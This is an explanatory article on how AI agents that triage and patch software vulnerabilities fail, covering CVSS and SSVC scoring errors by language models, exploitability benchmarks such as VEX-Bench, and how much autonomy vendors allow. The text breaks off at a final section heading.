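# How AI agents that triage and patch software vulnerabilities fail

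## What vulnerability management agents do

Vulnerability management is the process of finding security flaws in the software an organisation runs or writes, deciding which of them matter, and removing those before an attacker can use them. Until recently, people did this work with scanners and ticket queues, and it required a great deal of reading. Organisations are now starting to hand parts of it to AI agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system with a large language model at its core that plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adapts its next step to what it observes. An agent with the right credentials can log in to a server and patch it, rather than just explain how to, as a chatbot would.

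A vulnerability that becomes public normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A finding is a report, from a scanner or a researcher, that a particular system or codebase may contain a particular vulnerability. One CVE can produce thousands of findings in a large company, while a flaw in the company's own code may never get a CVE. A patch is a software change meant to remove the flaw.

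Agents differ in how much they are allowed to do on their own. Shahriar and colleagues grade this authority from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, the system only offers advice. At level 1, it is a copilot that assists a human operator. At level 2, it is an agent that carries out parts of the job but needs approval at critical points. At level 3, it plans and executes the whole job with little or no human intervention. The grade describes permission, not ability, so the same model can run at level 1 in one company and level 3 in another.

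Agents also differ in what they change. A company that writes software can let an agent edit the source code, usually through a pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone to merge it. A company that buys software from a vendor normally doesn't have the source code, so its agent selects and installs the vendor's patch. An agent that edits code can write a bad fix, while one that installs patches relies on the vendor for the fix but can install it on the wrong machine or at the wrong time.

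### Why organisations want to automate the work

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, counted 49,972 in 2025 (Computer Weekly, *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year*, 2026). Its median forecast for 2026 was about 59,000, but it considered 70,000 to 100,000 entirely possible. By June it expected a total near 66,000 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). In November, Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck put the year's total at 100,000, the top of the range FIRST had considered possible (The Straits Times, *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages*, 2026).

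AI tools that hunt for flaws account for much of the growth. Mozilla's engineers, for example, found and fixed 271 bugs for a single Firefox release with a harness built around Anthropic's models. Help Net Security also attributes some of the growth to cataloguers who widened their coverage and filled in old records. Either way, the fixes take work, and Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 of them in 2026 by mid-November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), compared with an average of around 100 a month the year before.

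Attackers use very few of these flaws, as far as anyone knows. Bressers counted 1,363 with known exploitation, or about 1.4% of the total. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a stricter public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. By Hackaday's count, it includes only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVEs from 2026. VulnCheck's figure may include older flaws, since its 2025 count covered every vulnerability whose exploitation first came to light that year, whenever it was disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) gives that 2025 count as 884.

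If the two VulnCheck counts are comparable, known exploitation rose by about 54% while disclosures doubled, so the share of vulnerabilities known to be exploited fell somewhat but the patching burden still grew. This is hard to reconcile with Help Net Security's report in June that the share of CVEs needing fast action had held steady and that the patching burden stays flat. When the total number of CVEs grows, a steady share means more of them need fast action.

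Speed matters as well as volume. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), written for Google's security consultancy Mandiant, cites a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before a patch exists. Fast patching cannot help during that week, but it shortens the period of exposure afterwards. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites after the maintainers of the PHP programming language fixed a serious flaw on 21 October. On five networks whose operators update PHP for their customers, 95.6% of sites reported a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers whose owners install their own updates, 12.5% did so within two days and only 22.7% within two weeks. CISA listed the flaw as exploited five days after the fix.

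IPinfo does not credit AI with any of this; central control over updates was enough. A language model might help by reading the findings and identifying the few in a thousand that need urgent patching. Rushing patches is risky, though, and security specialists named it as a likely factor in several outages in November 2026.

### One finding from scan to closure

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 servers and 1,000 open findings. If its findings resembled VulnCheck's totals for 2026, about 14 would concern vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. At half an hour per finding, one analyst would need 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work, to assess all 1,000, and new findings would arrive in the meantime.

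One of the 1,000 findings comes from a scanner that examined a server taking customers' orders over the internet. The server appears to run a library with a known flaw.

**Detection.** The scanner lists the installed software and compares version numbers with published CVEs. For the firm's own code, other tools parse the source or feed hostile input to the running program. The agent reads the scanners' output, the inventory of machines and perhaps the code, and decides whether several reports describe the same flaw on the same machine. It usually needs only read access. The evidence can be weak, however. IPinfo notes that some Linux distributions install a fix without changing the version number, so a scanner that relies on that number will keep reporting the flaw after it has been fixed.

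**Triage.** This is the step where someone or something decides which findings are real, which matter here, and in what order to fix them. It involves the most reading. The agent may take in the vendor's advisory, threat reports, network settings, source code and old tickets, together with several standard signals:

- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, turns a vulnerability's properties into a severity score from 0 to 10.
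- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, gives a statistical estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days.
- The KEV catalogue records whether CISA knows of exploitation already.
- VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable statement of whether a known vulnerability affects a given product, and why.

None of these signals describes the order server, so the agent still has to judge reachability (whether the program can execute the vulnerable code) and exploitability (whether an attacker could use the flaw in this system as the firm has configured it). Both are easier to judge with a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw, often by causing a crash.

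Czarniak offers a sample formula for combining the evidence. Each component runs from 0 to 100:

Score = 0.20 × severity + 0.40 × asset + 0.40 × threat

Severity is the CVSS score times ten. The asset value is 100 for an internet-facing machine that holds customer data and 25 for an internal one with nothing sensitive. The threat value is 100 if relevant attackers are exploiting the flaw, 75 if a proof of concept exists, and 25 if exploitation is theoretical and highly complex. Suppose the order server's flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a public proof of concept. The result is 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 89.6. If the inventory wrongly lists the server as internal and free of sensitive data, the result drops to 59.6. Czarniak also wants the EPSS percentage to feed directly into the threat value, but doesn't explain how to combine a 2% probability with a proof of concept worth 75.

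Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of adding scores together. The analyst answers a few questions about the flaw and its setting, and the answers lead to an action. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC with CISA in 2019. The version in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* uses five inputs, including exploitation status and the effect on public well-being, to reach one of four decisions, ranging from "Track" (no action for now) to "Act" (fix as soon as possible).

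In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires US federal agencies to rank their patching by risk, and a companion decision tree turns the ranking into deadlines. Each deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the asset is publicly exposed, whether attackers can reliably automate exploitation, and whether a successful exploit gives them partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations. In two of them the agency can wait for the next major upgrade. In five it must fix the flaw within three days, and in three of those five it must also do a forensic check for signs of compromise. Each organisation has to establish for itself whether an asset is exposed, while the other three answers concern the vulnerability and are the same for everyone. For a flaw outside the KEV catalogue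 that attackers can reliably exploit by automation to gain total control, the deadline is three days on an exposed machine and 60 days on any other.

**Patch writing or selection.** If the flaw is in the firm's own code, the agent reads the surrounding program and drafts a change. It needs write access to the repository to do this. Czarniak would restrict the agent to pull requests and give it short-lived credentials that work for one repository and one branch. If the flaw is in a vendor's library, the agent reads the release notes and picks the patch that suits the installed version.

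Sometimes a vulnerability has no patch yet, or the patch requires a restart that the firm has to postpone. The agent may then propose a compensating control, which is a protection that lowers the risk from an unpatched vulnerability. A common example is a firewall rule that blocks traffic to the affected service. Creating one requires access to the firewall.

**Testing.** For repaired source code, Czarniak recommends rerunning the original proof of concept to check that it no longer works, and running the ordinary regression tests to check that older features still work. A human engineer then reviews the logic. Testing a vendor's patch requires installing it on a copy of the order system and checking whether orders still go through. The agent reads the test results and decides whether they are good enough. It needs to run code, preferably in an isolated environment with synthetic data.

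**Deployment.** The agent needs its broadest permissions at this stage, typically administrator rights on production servers and permission to restart services. It decides when to install a patch, on which machines, and when to stop. To make those decisions well, it has to read maintenance calendars, records of service dependencies, and live monitoring data. The usual precaution is a staged rollout. For example, a firm might patch 10 servers, watch them for a day, and go on to 100 before patching the rest.

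**Closure.** The agent rescans the server, checks that the service is healthy and closes the ticket. It needs only limited permissions in the ticketing system, but people stop looking at a ticket once it is closed. If the firm has chosen not to patch, someone should record the reason and formally accept the risk. Czarniak also asks for a permanent log of the model version that proposed the fix, the test results and the engineer who approved it.

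### How much agents do without approval

The clearest product document, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, describes an agent that recommends fixes for an administrator to carry out. As of May 2026, the agent was in limited preview for selected customers. It reads vulnerability data from Microsoft Defender, ranks the threats by factors such as CVSS score and the number of affected devices, and writes step-by-step instructions. The setup calls for read-only roles. An administrator has to start each run by hand and, after applying a fix, can mark the suggestion as applied. Microsoft claims that the agent can reduce the time needed to investigate and remediate threats, but gives no figure.

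Some details in the documentation matter more than that claim. Nobody can pause or stop the agent once it has started. By default it runs with the identity and permissions of the administrator who set it up, so a careless setup could give it more access than it needs. Its lists of exposed devices also leave out Windows Server, so the invented firm, with its 10,000 servers, would get almost nothing from it.

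For source code, Czarniak cites CodeMender, Google's code-repair agent, as an example of automated remediation, and adds that it was not publicly available in July 2026. The advice is that agents should propose changes, while tested workflows with fixed logic should carry out containment. This caution is more telling because Google sells security tools and has an interest in their adoption.

Mondoo, a security company, also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its co-founder and chief product officer claims in TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities* that the technology for automated remediation already exists, but that customers tightly restrict it, only let it observe, or don't use it. The claim is based on conversations with security chiefs, and the article gives no count. Shahriar and colleagues, who surveyed 274 papers, similarly found that defensive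 agents are less autonomous than offensive ones and often have to wait for human approval.

In the documented products, an agent ranks findings and drafts fixes, and a person approves the change. None of these vendors describes a product that takes a finding all the way to an installed patch unattended. This is weak evidence about the whole market, because other vendors may sell such products and customers can switch off approval steps without telling anyone. Unattended patching is not unusual, since the hosting companies in IPinfo's study already update thousands of sites without any action by the sites' owners. Letting a language model make the judgements is newer, and it can go wrong at every step.

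| Step | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|
| Detection | The scanner misses a flaw or reports one that is not there |
| Triage | The agent ranks a dangerous flaw too low or dismisses it as unexploitable |
| Patch writing or selection | The fix leaves the flaw in place or opens a new one |
| Testing | The tests pass because none of them covers what the patch broke |
| Deployment | The patch stops a running service or disturbs another protection |
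| Closure | The agent closes a finding that is still open, or nobody reopens it when conditions change |

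## Wrong severity scores

Triage often begins with a CVSS score. An agent can look up the score for many published CVEs, but some have none. By mid-2024, analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had processed fewer than 10% of the 12,700 CVEs that had arrived since February, according to *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025). Flaws in a firm's own code and new reports from outside researchers also come without an agreed score. Without a score to look up, the agent has to derive one from a written description. In published tests, language models often got the score wrong, more often too high than too low.

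### How a CVSS score works

Under CVSS version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions, called metrics, about a flaw. The eight answers together are called a vector. FIRST, which maintains the standard, assigns a number to every possible answer except those for scope, which determines which formula produces the score.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
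| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (low 0.68 and high 0.50 if scope changes) |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or changed |
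| Confidentiality | How much information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Availability | How much of the service stops working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four answers give the exploitability sub-score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

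The last three combine into an impact sub-score (ISS), which feeds into one of two impact formulas:

ISS = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS

Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

If the impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise, the analyst adds impact and exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope has changed, caps the result at 10, and rounds it up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

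FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a simple crafted request. The attacker works over the network and needs no account, no help from a user and no special conditions. The scope is unchanged, the loss of confidentiality is high, and integrity and availability are unaffected.

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

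ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Base score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 (High)

If the analyst reasons that anyone with the password could log in and alter files, and so changes integrity from none to high, the ISS becomes 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.806 and the impact 5.177. This one change raises the total to 9.064, which rounds up to 9.1 and moves the flaw from High to Critical.

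FIRST rejects that reasoning. Its guide says "Impact should stop there" because nobody has shown that the attacker can reach a login prompt. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine, the guide allows the extra step, because that person can log in again as the administrator.

### How models score bug bounty reports

In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform where outside researchers earn money by reporting flaws in AI and machine-learning software. The answer key was the full vector that the vendor and the researcher had agreed on for each report. The team tried prompts with and without a worked example, and with and without instructions to reason step by step. They skipped the step-by-step prompts for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons that way, leaving 30 combinations of model and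 prompt.

The best combinations assigned the correct severity level to 119 of the 240 reports (49.58%). Always answering "Medium" would have been correct for 94 (39.17%). A conventional text classifier reached 42.92%. The best language models' lead over it is barely distinguishable from chance, given a margin of error of about six percentage points. Further training on about 4,000 other bounty reports raised one small model to 56.25%, but that figure is inflated because the team picked the training settings based on results from the same 240 reports.

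Many of the errors were large. Even the most accurate combination was off by 1.58 points on average, and every combination missed by more than three points on at least 14.6% of its answers. Every combination also overestimated at least 45.4% of the reports, and the worst overestimated 91.0%. (Any score above the agreed one counts as an overestimate, even if the difference is a tenth of a point.)

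Feng and colleagues conclude that models overestimate severity far more often than they underestimate it. This can't be true of every combination, because one underestimated 47.9% of the reports and so could have overestimated at most 52.1%.

The tendency to score flaws too high is clearest for minor ones. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low. Feng and colleagues point out that one plausible route to serious damage is enough for a high score, so a low score implies that no such route exists. People who write bounty reports rarely prove this and have little reason to try, since rewards typically grow with severity.

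### Why the scores come out too high

To find the causes, the team examined the models' reasoning on four reports in depth. They identified three misreadings.

Models often score potential damage as though it had already happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and its author mentioned that the attacker could use this to plant a webshell, a small program that accepts commands over the web. The agreed vector rated the loss of confidentiality as none, because the flaw itself discloses no data, but every model that gave a usable rating chose high. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files would let the attacker run code, which would expose data. Counting altered files as part of the damage from a leaked password is the same mistake.

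Models also mistake a large impact for a change of scope. Scope changes only when the vulnerable software and the damaged resource come under different security authorities, however bad the damage is. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all of the operating system's files. The scope is unchanged because Word and the files come under the same authority, but all eight models answered that it had changed. In the password example, the same mistake would raise the score from 7.5 to 8.6.

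When a report lacks information needed to score a vulnerability, models tend to choose the more severe answer, often even when their output mentions the gap. For example, a report on a software library may omit whether an attacker can reach the faulty function over a network. Feng and colleagues argue that choosing the more severe answer breaches the standard because assessors should score only what the report supports.

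FIRST recommends some of the pessimism that Feng and colleagues count as error. Under its guidance, a base score reflects the "reasonable worst case" across different environments, and an analyst scoring a library on its own should assume that programs will feed it hostile data from a network if that is a realistic use. All eight metrics are mandatory, so the analyst cannot answer "unknown". The other two misreadings contradict explicit rules.

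Four reports are enough to show that these mistakes occur, but not how often. The team did not count them across all 240.

### Newer models and disputed answers

Most of the eight models are old. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-3.5-turbo and four small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues left out the newest models because of their cost. They argue that the omission matters little, since the stronger models in their test were hardly more accurate than the weaker ones. But that comparison can't show how much later models have improved. The small models are still relevant because a vendor may be unwilling to send details of an unpatched flaw to an outside service and so need a model it can run itself.

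The team tested a frontier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. They gave it a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, and it made no arithmetic errors. A current frontier model also got the Word example right, though it may have memorized the answer from the specification.

Claude Opus 5.5 still speculated about damage. One of the four reports described a website that let users change an account's e-mail address without re-entering the password. The model reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw at 6.1. The researchers had another model instance rewrite the report to put observed effects and claimed consequences in separate fields, and the score fell to 4.2. An earlier rewrite, which said explicitly that the reporter had not claimed a takeover, had produced a score of 2.4, so the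 wording of the rewrite accounts for part of the change.

The correct score for this flaw is disputed. NVD gave it 3.5 (Low), while Huntr published 8.1 (High), so 6.1 is too high by NVD's score and too low by Huntr's. The answer key for the 240 reports came from Huntr. NVD's and Huntr's scores differed on three of the four reports. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defensible judgements, and Feng and colleagues say they cannot tell how many. People are also inconsistent. In a study by Wunder and others, cited by Jafarikhah and colleagues, 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they reassessed the same vulnerabilities.

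### Why 79% per metric is less than it sounds

Shorter and more neutral descriptions might be easier to score. Jafarikhah and colleagues gave six models the official descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs, typically a few hundred characters long. They withheld the CVE numbers because models that had them tended to recall the published vector rather than work it out. GPT-5 did best, averaging 79% accuracy across the metrics, compared with 57.4% for always choosing each metric's most common answer. Its accuracy ranged from 68% on availability to 89% on user interaction. On attack complexity it got 84.7%, less than a percentage point better than always answering "low".

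An average of 79% per metric does not mean that 79% of the vectors were correct. A vector is correct only if all eight answers are. If the errors were independent of one another, the chance of this would be:

0.79⁸ = 0.152, or about 15%

The assumption that errors are independent is only illustrative, because a vague description can cause errors on several metrics at once and some metrics are correlated. In the CVE data, for example, flaws that damage integrity often damage confidentiality too. GPT-5's per-metric accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 68% of its vectors being fully correct. The share would be 0% if the errors were spread across as many CVEs as possible, and 68%, its accuracy on its weakest metric, if they overlapped as much as possible. A wrong vector may still produce the right severity level.

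Asking a second model would not help much. All six models gave the wrong availability score for the same 28.7% of the CVEs. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a classifier to combine the six models' answers, average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 79.5%.

### SSVC decisions have the same problem

An agent that uses SSVC still has to answer its decision-tree questions. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four models answer them for 384 CVEs and used a program to turn the answers into decisions. The questions covered exploitation, whether attackers can automate it, technical impact, and the effect on the organisation's mission and people's well-being. The researchers compared these decisions with those that follow from CISA's annotations, using invented settings, such as a power plant, to supply the answer on mission and well-being.

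In the power-plant setting, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.10 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the correct decisions were "Track", the least urgent, but every model overstated urgency more often than it understated it. Only Gemini Flash 1.5 produced more correct decisions than overly urgent ones. DeepSeek R1 did somewhat better on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, which means many of its errors were small.

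These results come from older, cheaper models. The other two were GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Al Haddad and colleagues excluded the premium models of the time because of their price. The study is evidence that switching from CVSS to SSVC does not by itself prevent overestimation, but it doesn't show how a current model would perform.

### How overestimation hides dangerous findings

When repair capacity is fixed, an exaggerated severity score can delay the repair of a dangerous vulnerability, because the inflated finding uses some of that capacity. If capacity were unlimited, the worst outcome would be an unnecessary repair.

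Suppose the invented firm can repair 100 findings a week. Of its 1,000 open findings, 100 are urgent, including the 14 that concern vulnerabilities attackers have already used. With correct scores, the team would repair all 100 in the first week. Now suppose the agent scores those 100 correctly but also lifts a third of the other 900 into the same top level. The top level then holds 400 findings. If the team works through them in no particular order, the expected number of urgent findings it repairs in the first week is:

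100 × 100 / 400 = 25

Three or four of these would be among the 14. The other 75 urgent findings stay open longer, and the last may wait until the fourth week, even though the agent has not dismissed any dangerous findings. If it had inflated the scores of 600 findings instead of 300, the team would repair only about 14 urgent ones in the first week.

Uneven inflation of severity scores does much more harm than uniform inflation because it changes the order of the queue. For example, Low findings may rise to High while Critical ones have little room to rise. If the agent added exactly one point to every score, the order would stay the same, except where scores reached the cap of 10. Feng and colleagues suggest that random errors in both directions are less harmful than systematic inflation. Whether that is true depends on the queue, because random errors also change the order, and underestimating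 a dangerous finding directly moves it down.

Other signals can limit the damage. CVSS contributes only 20% of the score in Czarniak's proposed formula, so a mistaken rise from 7.5 to 9.1 adds just 3.2 points out of 100. This protection weakens if the agent also exaggerates the threat or the value of the asset. The firm could also move everything in the KEV catalogue to the front of the queue, but if the findings entered the catalogue at the same rate as 2026's CVEs have, it would list only about two of the 1,000.

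### Calculating the score in code

Arithmetic errors are the easiest to remove. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA-3.1-405B both gave 9.8 for a vector with the most severe answer to every question, including a change of scope. The correct score is 10.0, and the same vector would score 9.8 only if its scope were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 used a figure it recalled from an official calculator, and LLaMA used a made-up numerical weight for scope.

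The remedy is to have the model produce only the CVSS vector and let ordinary code calculate the score, using the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. A benchmark in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) works this way and counts a vector that the code can't read as an error of 10 points, the maximum. An agent in use should reject an unreadable vector and have the model generate a new one.

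Small calculation errors can make code round a severity score up too far. Many programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which a naive function would round up to 0.4. FIRST therefore recommends multiplying the result by 100,000, converting it to the nearest whole number, and rounding it using whole-number arithmetic.

Calculating a severity score correctly does not fix an error in the vector. When a report does not give enough information to settle a metric, Feng and colleagues propose that the tool list the possible values and choose among them by a stated policy. They also propose sending a High or Critical finding to a person if its score depends on a speculative chain of events, a change of scope or missing information.

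Sometimes the information an agent lacks for scoring a flaw is in the firm's own code. Under FIRST's guidance, a product that includes a vulnerable library but never calls the faulty function scores 0 for that flaw, however high the library's own score. To apply that rule, an agent has to judge whether the flaw is exploitable in the product. The VEX-Bench benchmark tests this ability.

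## Wrong verdicts on whether a flaw is exploitable

If an agent decides that nobody can exploit a flaw, it closes the finding, and the repair may never happen. An inflated severity score may delay a repair, but the finding stays in the queue. In VEX terms, a product is "affected" if an attacker could exploit the flaw in it and "not affected" otherwise. A false "not affected" is usually the more harmful mistake, and agents make it often in published tests, even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

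### The chain an agent has to check

Suppose the scanner reports that the invented firm's order server contains an image library with a known flaw. An attacker can exploit the flaw there only if four things are true:

1. **The vulnerable component is present.** The server has the library, in a version that contains the flaw.
2. **The vulnerable code is reachable.** The order program calls the faulty function, either directly or through another library.
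3. **An attacker controls the input.** For example, a picture that a customer uploads gets to the function without passing a check that would stop the attack.
4. **The configuration and environment permit the attack.** The firm has switched on the relevant feature and runs an operating system on which the flaw works.

"Affected" requires all four links to hold, whereas one broken link is enough for "not affected". An agent examining an exploitable flaw therefore has four chances to dismiss it by mistake. If it wrongly judges each link to be broken 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false "not affected" is:

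1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, or about 19%

Dismissing a flaw is also harder to justify than confirming one. An agent can confirm a flaw with one execution that triggers it, but to dismiss the flaw it has to show that no execution can trigger it (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*).

One example is a real bug in an Android audio driver. The driver rejects any user-supplied value above 16, then uses the value as the limit of a loop that writes to an array of 16 elements. This check is not enough, because the value is a 64-bit number and the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower 32 bits. If a user supplies −4,294,967,279, it passes the check because it is below 16, but the copy turns it into 17. The loop then writes past the end of the array. A language-model filter and human reviewers had both overlooked this bug.

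### Reachable does not mean exploitable

A reachable flaw may still not be exploitable if another condition for an attack isn't met. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the MongoDB database that includes Brotli, a compression library with a known buffer overflow. MongoDB can potentially reach the flaw, but its default settings use three other compression methods for network messages, so an attacker can't send data to the vulnerable code. A call graph, which maps the functions that call one another, doesn't show this restriction. The verdict that the flaw isn't exploitable holds only while those settings remain in place.

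An old version of the nginx web server, by contrast, came with a version of the OpenSSL encryption library that contained Heartbleed, a flaw that lets an attacker read the server's memory. All four links hold here, because anyone who can open an encrypted connection to the server can send the malformed message that triggers the flaw.

Reachability tools raise false alarms and also miss real vulnerabilities. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 30 Go cases, seven of which were truly affected. OSV-Scanner, which matches version numbers against a vulnerability database, flagged all seven but also raised 22 false alarms. With its reachability analysis switched on, it raised 15 false alarms and missed one of the seven. Another reachability tool, govulncheck, has to build the project first. It built only 19 of the 30 cases and caught two of the seven affected ones.

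### How nine models did on VEX-Bench

VEX-Bench tests whether language models can check the whole chain. Each of its 75 cases pairs a popular open-source project in Python, Java or Go with a CVE in an outside library. The agent receives the project's source code and the CVE number, and has to look up the flaw itself and find the few relevant calls in the code. The median codebase has about 273,000 lines.

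Five annotators with experience in software engineering and security labelled the cases, spending about half an hour on each. They judged 22 projects (29.3%) affected and 53 not affected. Of the 53, 38 were not affected because the vulnerable code was unreachable. The others either lacked the vulnerable component or didn't have the configuration or environment an attack needed.

Shi and colleagues ran nine models three times each. The table shows average counts per run, calculated from the percentages they reported. Recall is the share of affected cases that a model identified.

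| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Affected cases missed (of 22) | Errors on unaffected cases (of 53) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 72.7% | 6.0 | 2.0 | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 87.9% | 2.7 | 6.0 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 68.2% | 7.0 | 4.7 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 68.2% | 7.0 | 5.0 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.2% | 53.0% | 10.3 | 3.0 | $0.27 |
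| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.8% | 5.3 | 8.3 | $0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.8% | 66.7% | 7.3 | 6.3 | $0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.9% | 40.9% | 13.0 | 7.3 | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 54.6% | 10.0 | 11.7 | $0.04 |

The errors include runs that timed out or gave an unusable answer, which were common only for MiniMax-M2.7.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most cases are unaffected. An agent that always answered "not affected" would be right 70.7% of the time and miss all 22 affected projects. GPT-5.4 mini gets 82.2% of cases right but misses nearly half of the affected ones.

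GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. GPT-5.5 misses about 6 affected cases and raises about 2 false alarms, while Opus misses about 2.7 and raises about 6. If a miss costs *m* and a false alarm costs *f*, Opus is the better choice when:

6*m* + 2*f* > 2.7*m* + 6*f*, or *m* > 1.2*f*

Missing an exploitable flaw harms most firms far more than 1.2 unnecessary patches do, so on these figures they should prefer Opus despite its slightly lower accuracy.

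The evidence for this preference is weak, since the models' recall differs by only three or four of the 22 affected cases. The 95% confidence intervals for recall are roughly 52% to 87% for GPT-5.5 and 67% to 95% for Opus.

### What the models got wrong

Errors clustered in projects that were truly affected and projects with unreachable code. Opus often called unreachable code vulnerable, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about as many errors in one group as in the other.

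Models were worse at giving the reason for a verdict than at the verdict itself. GPT-5.5 chose the right label, including the reason, in 78.2% of cases. Some of its errors are debatable. It often answered that an attack required a special configuration when the annotators had chosen unreachable code. Shi and colleagues reviewed five such cases by hand and found that both reasons fitted four of them, because the vulnerable code was unreachable under the default settings but another setting would activate it. These errors don't change the binary verdict, so they don't explain GPT-5.5's six misses.

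The reference labels are also uncertain. When the five annotators independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, which is interpreted like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. In the later cases, a second annotator confirmed 88.3% of the initial labels without revision. The annotators settled the other 11.7% by discussion, but that share is about as large as GPT-5.5's error rate.

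VEX-Bench also covers only source code and default settings. The invented firm's findings are about live servers, many of which run vendor software whose source code the agent can't read.

### Newer models still miss exploitable flaws

None of the nine models came out after April 2026. Barsch and colleagues tested eight models, including the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, on 54 cases, mostly in C and C++. The library had an exploitable flaw in 18 cases, a known flaw that was not exploitable through the application in another 18, and no known flaw in the remaining 18. Agents could also answer "potentially affected", which the team counted as affected.

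Even with this generous counting, the models caught only 35% to 74% of the exploitable cases when working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69%. The models also raised many false alarms. Six of the eight cleared fewer than 34% of the libraries that had no known flaw.

The cases and instructions differ from VEX-Bench's, so the results don't show that newer models are worse than older ones. Part of the low recall comes from the setup, which didn't force agents to examine the right version. The team reviewed 32 assessments of exploitable cases by hand. In nine of them (28%), the agent examined a newer release, found the fix there and answered "not affected". For example, Gemma 4 assessed OpenSSL 4.0 when the case specified the vulnerable version 1.1.1m. The models missed about 40% of the exploitable cases on average, so this mistake could account for most of the misses.

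The mistake concerns the first link in the chain, and it is easy to prevent by giving the agent only the installed version. Another common mistake is harder to prevent. In 37 of the 96 assessments the team reviewed, the agent found no evidence of something and took that as evidence that it didn't exist. For instance, an agent that searches the order program for a function's name and finds nothing may conclude that the program never calls the function, although another library may call it.

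### Language models as alert filters

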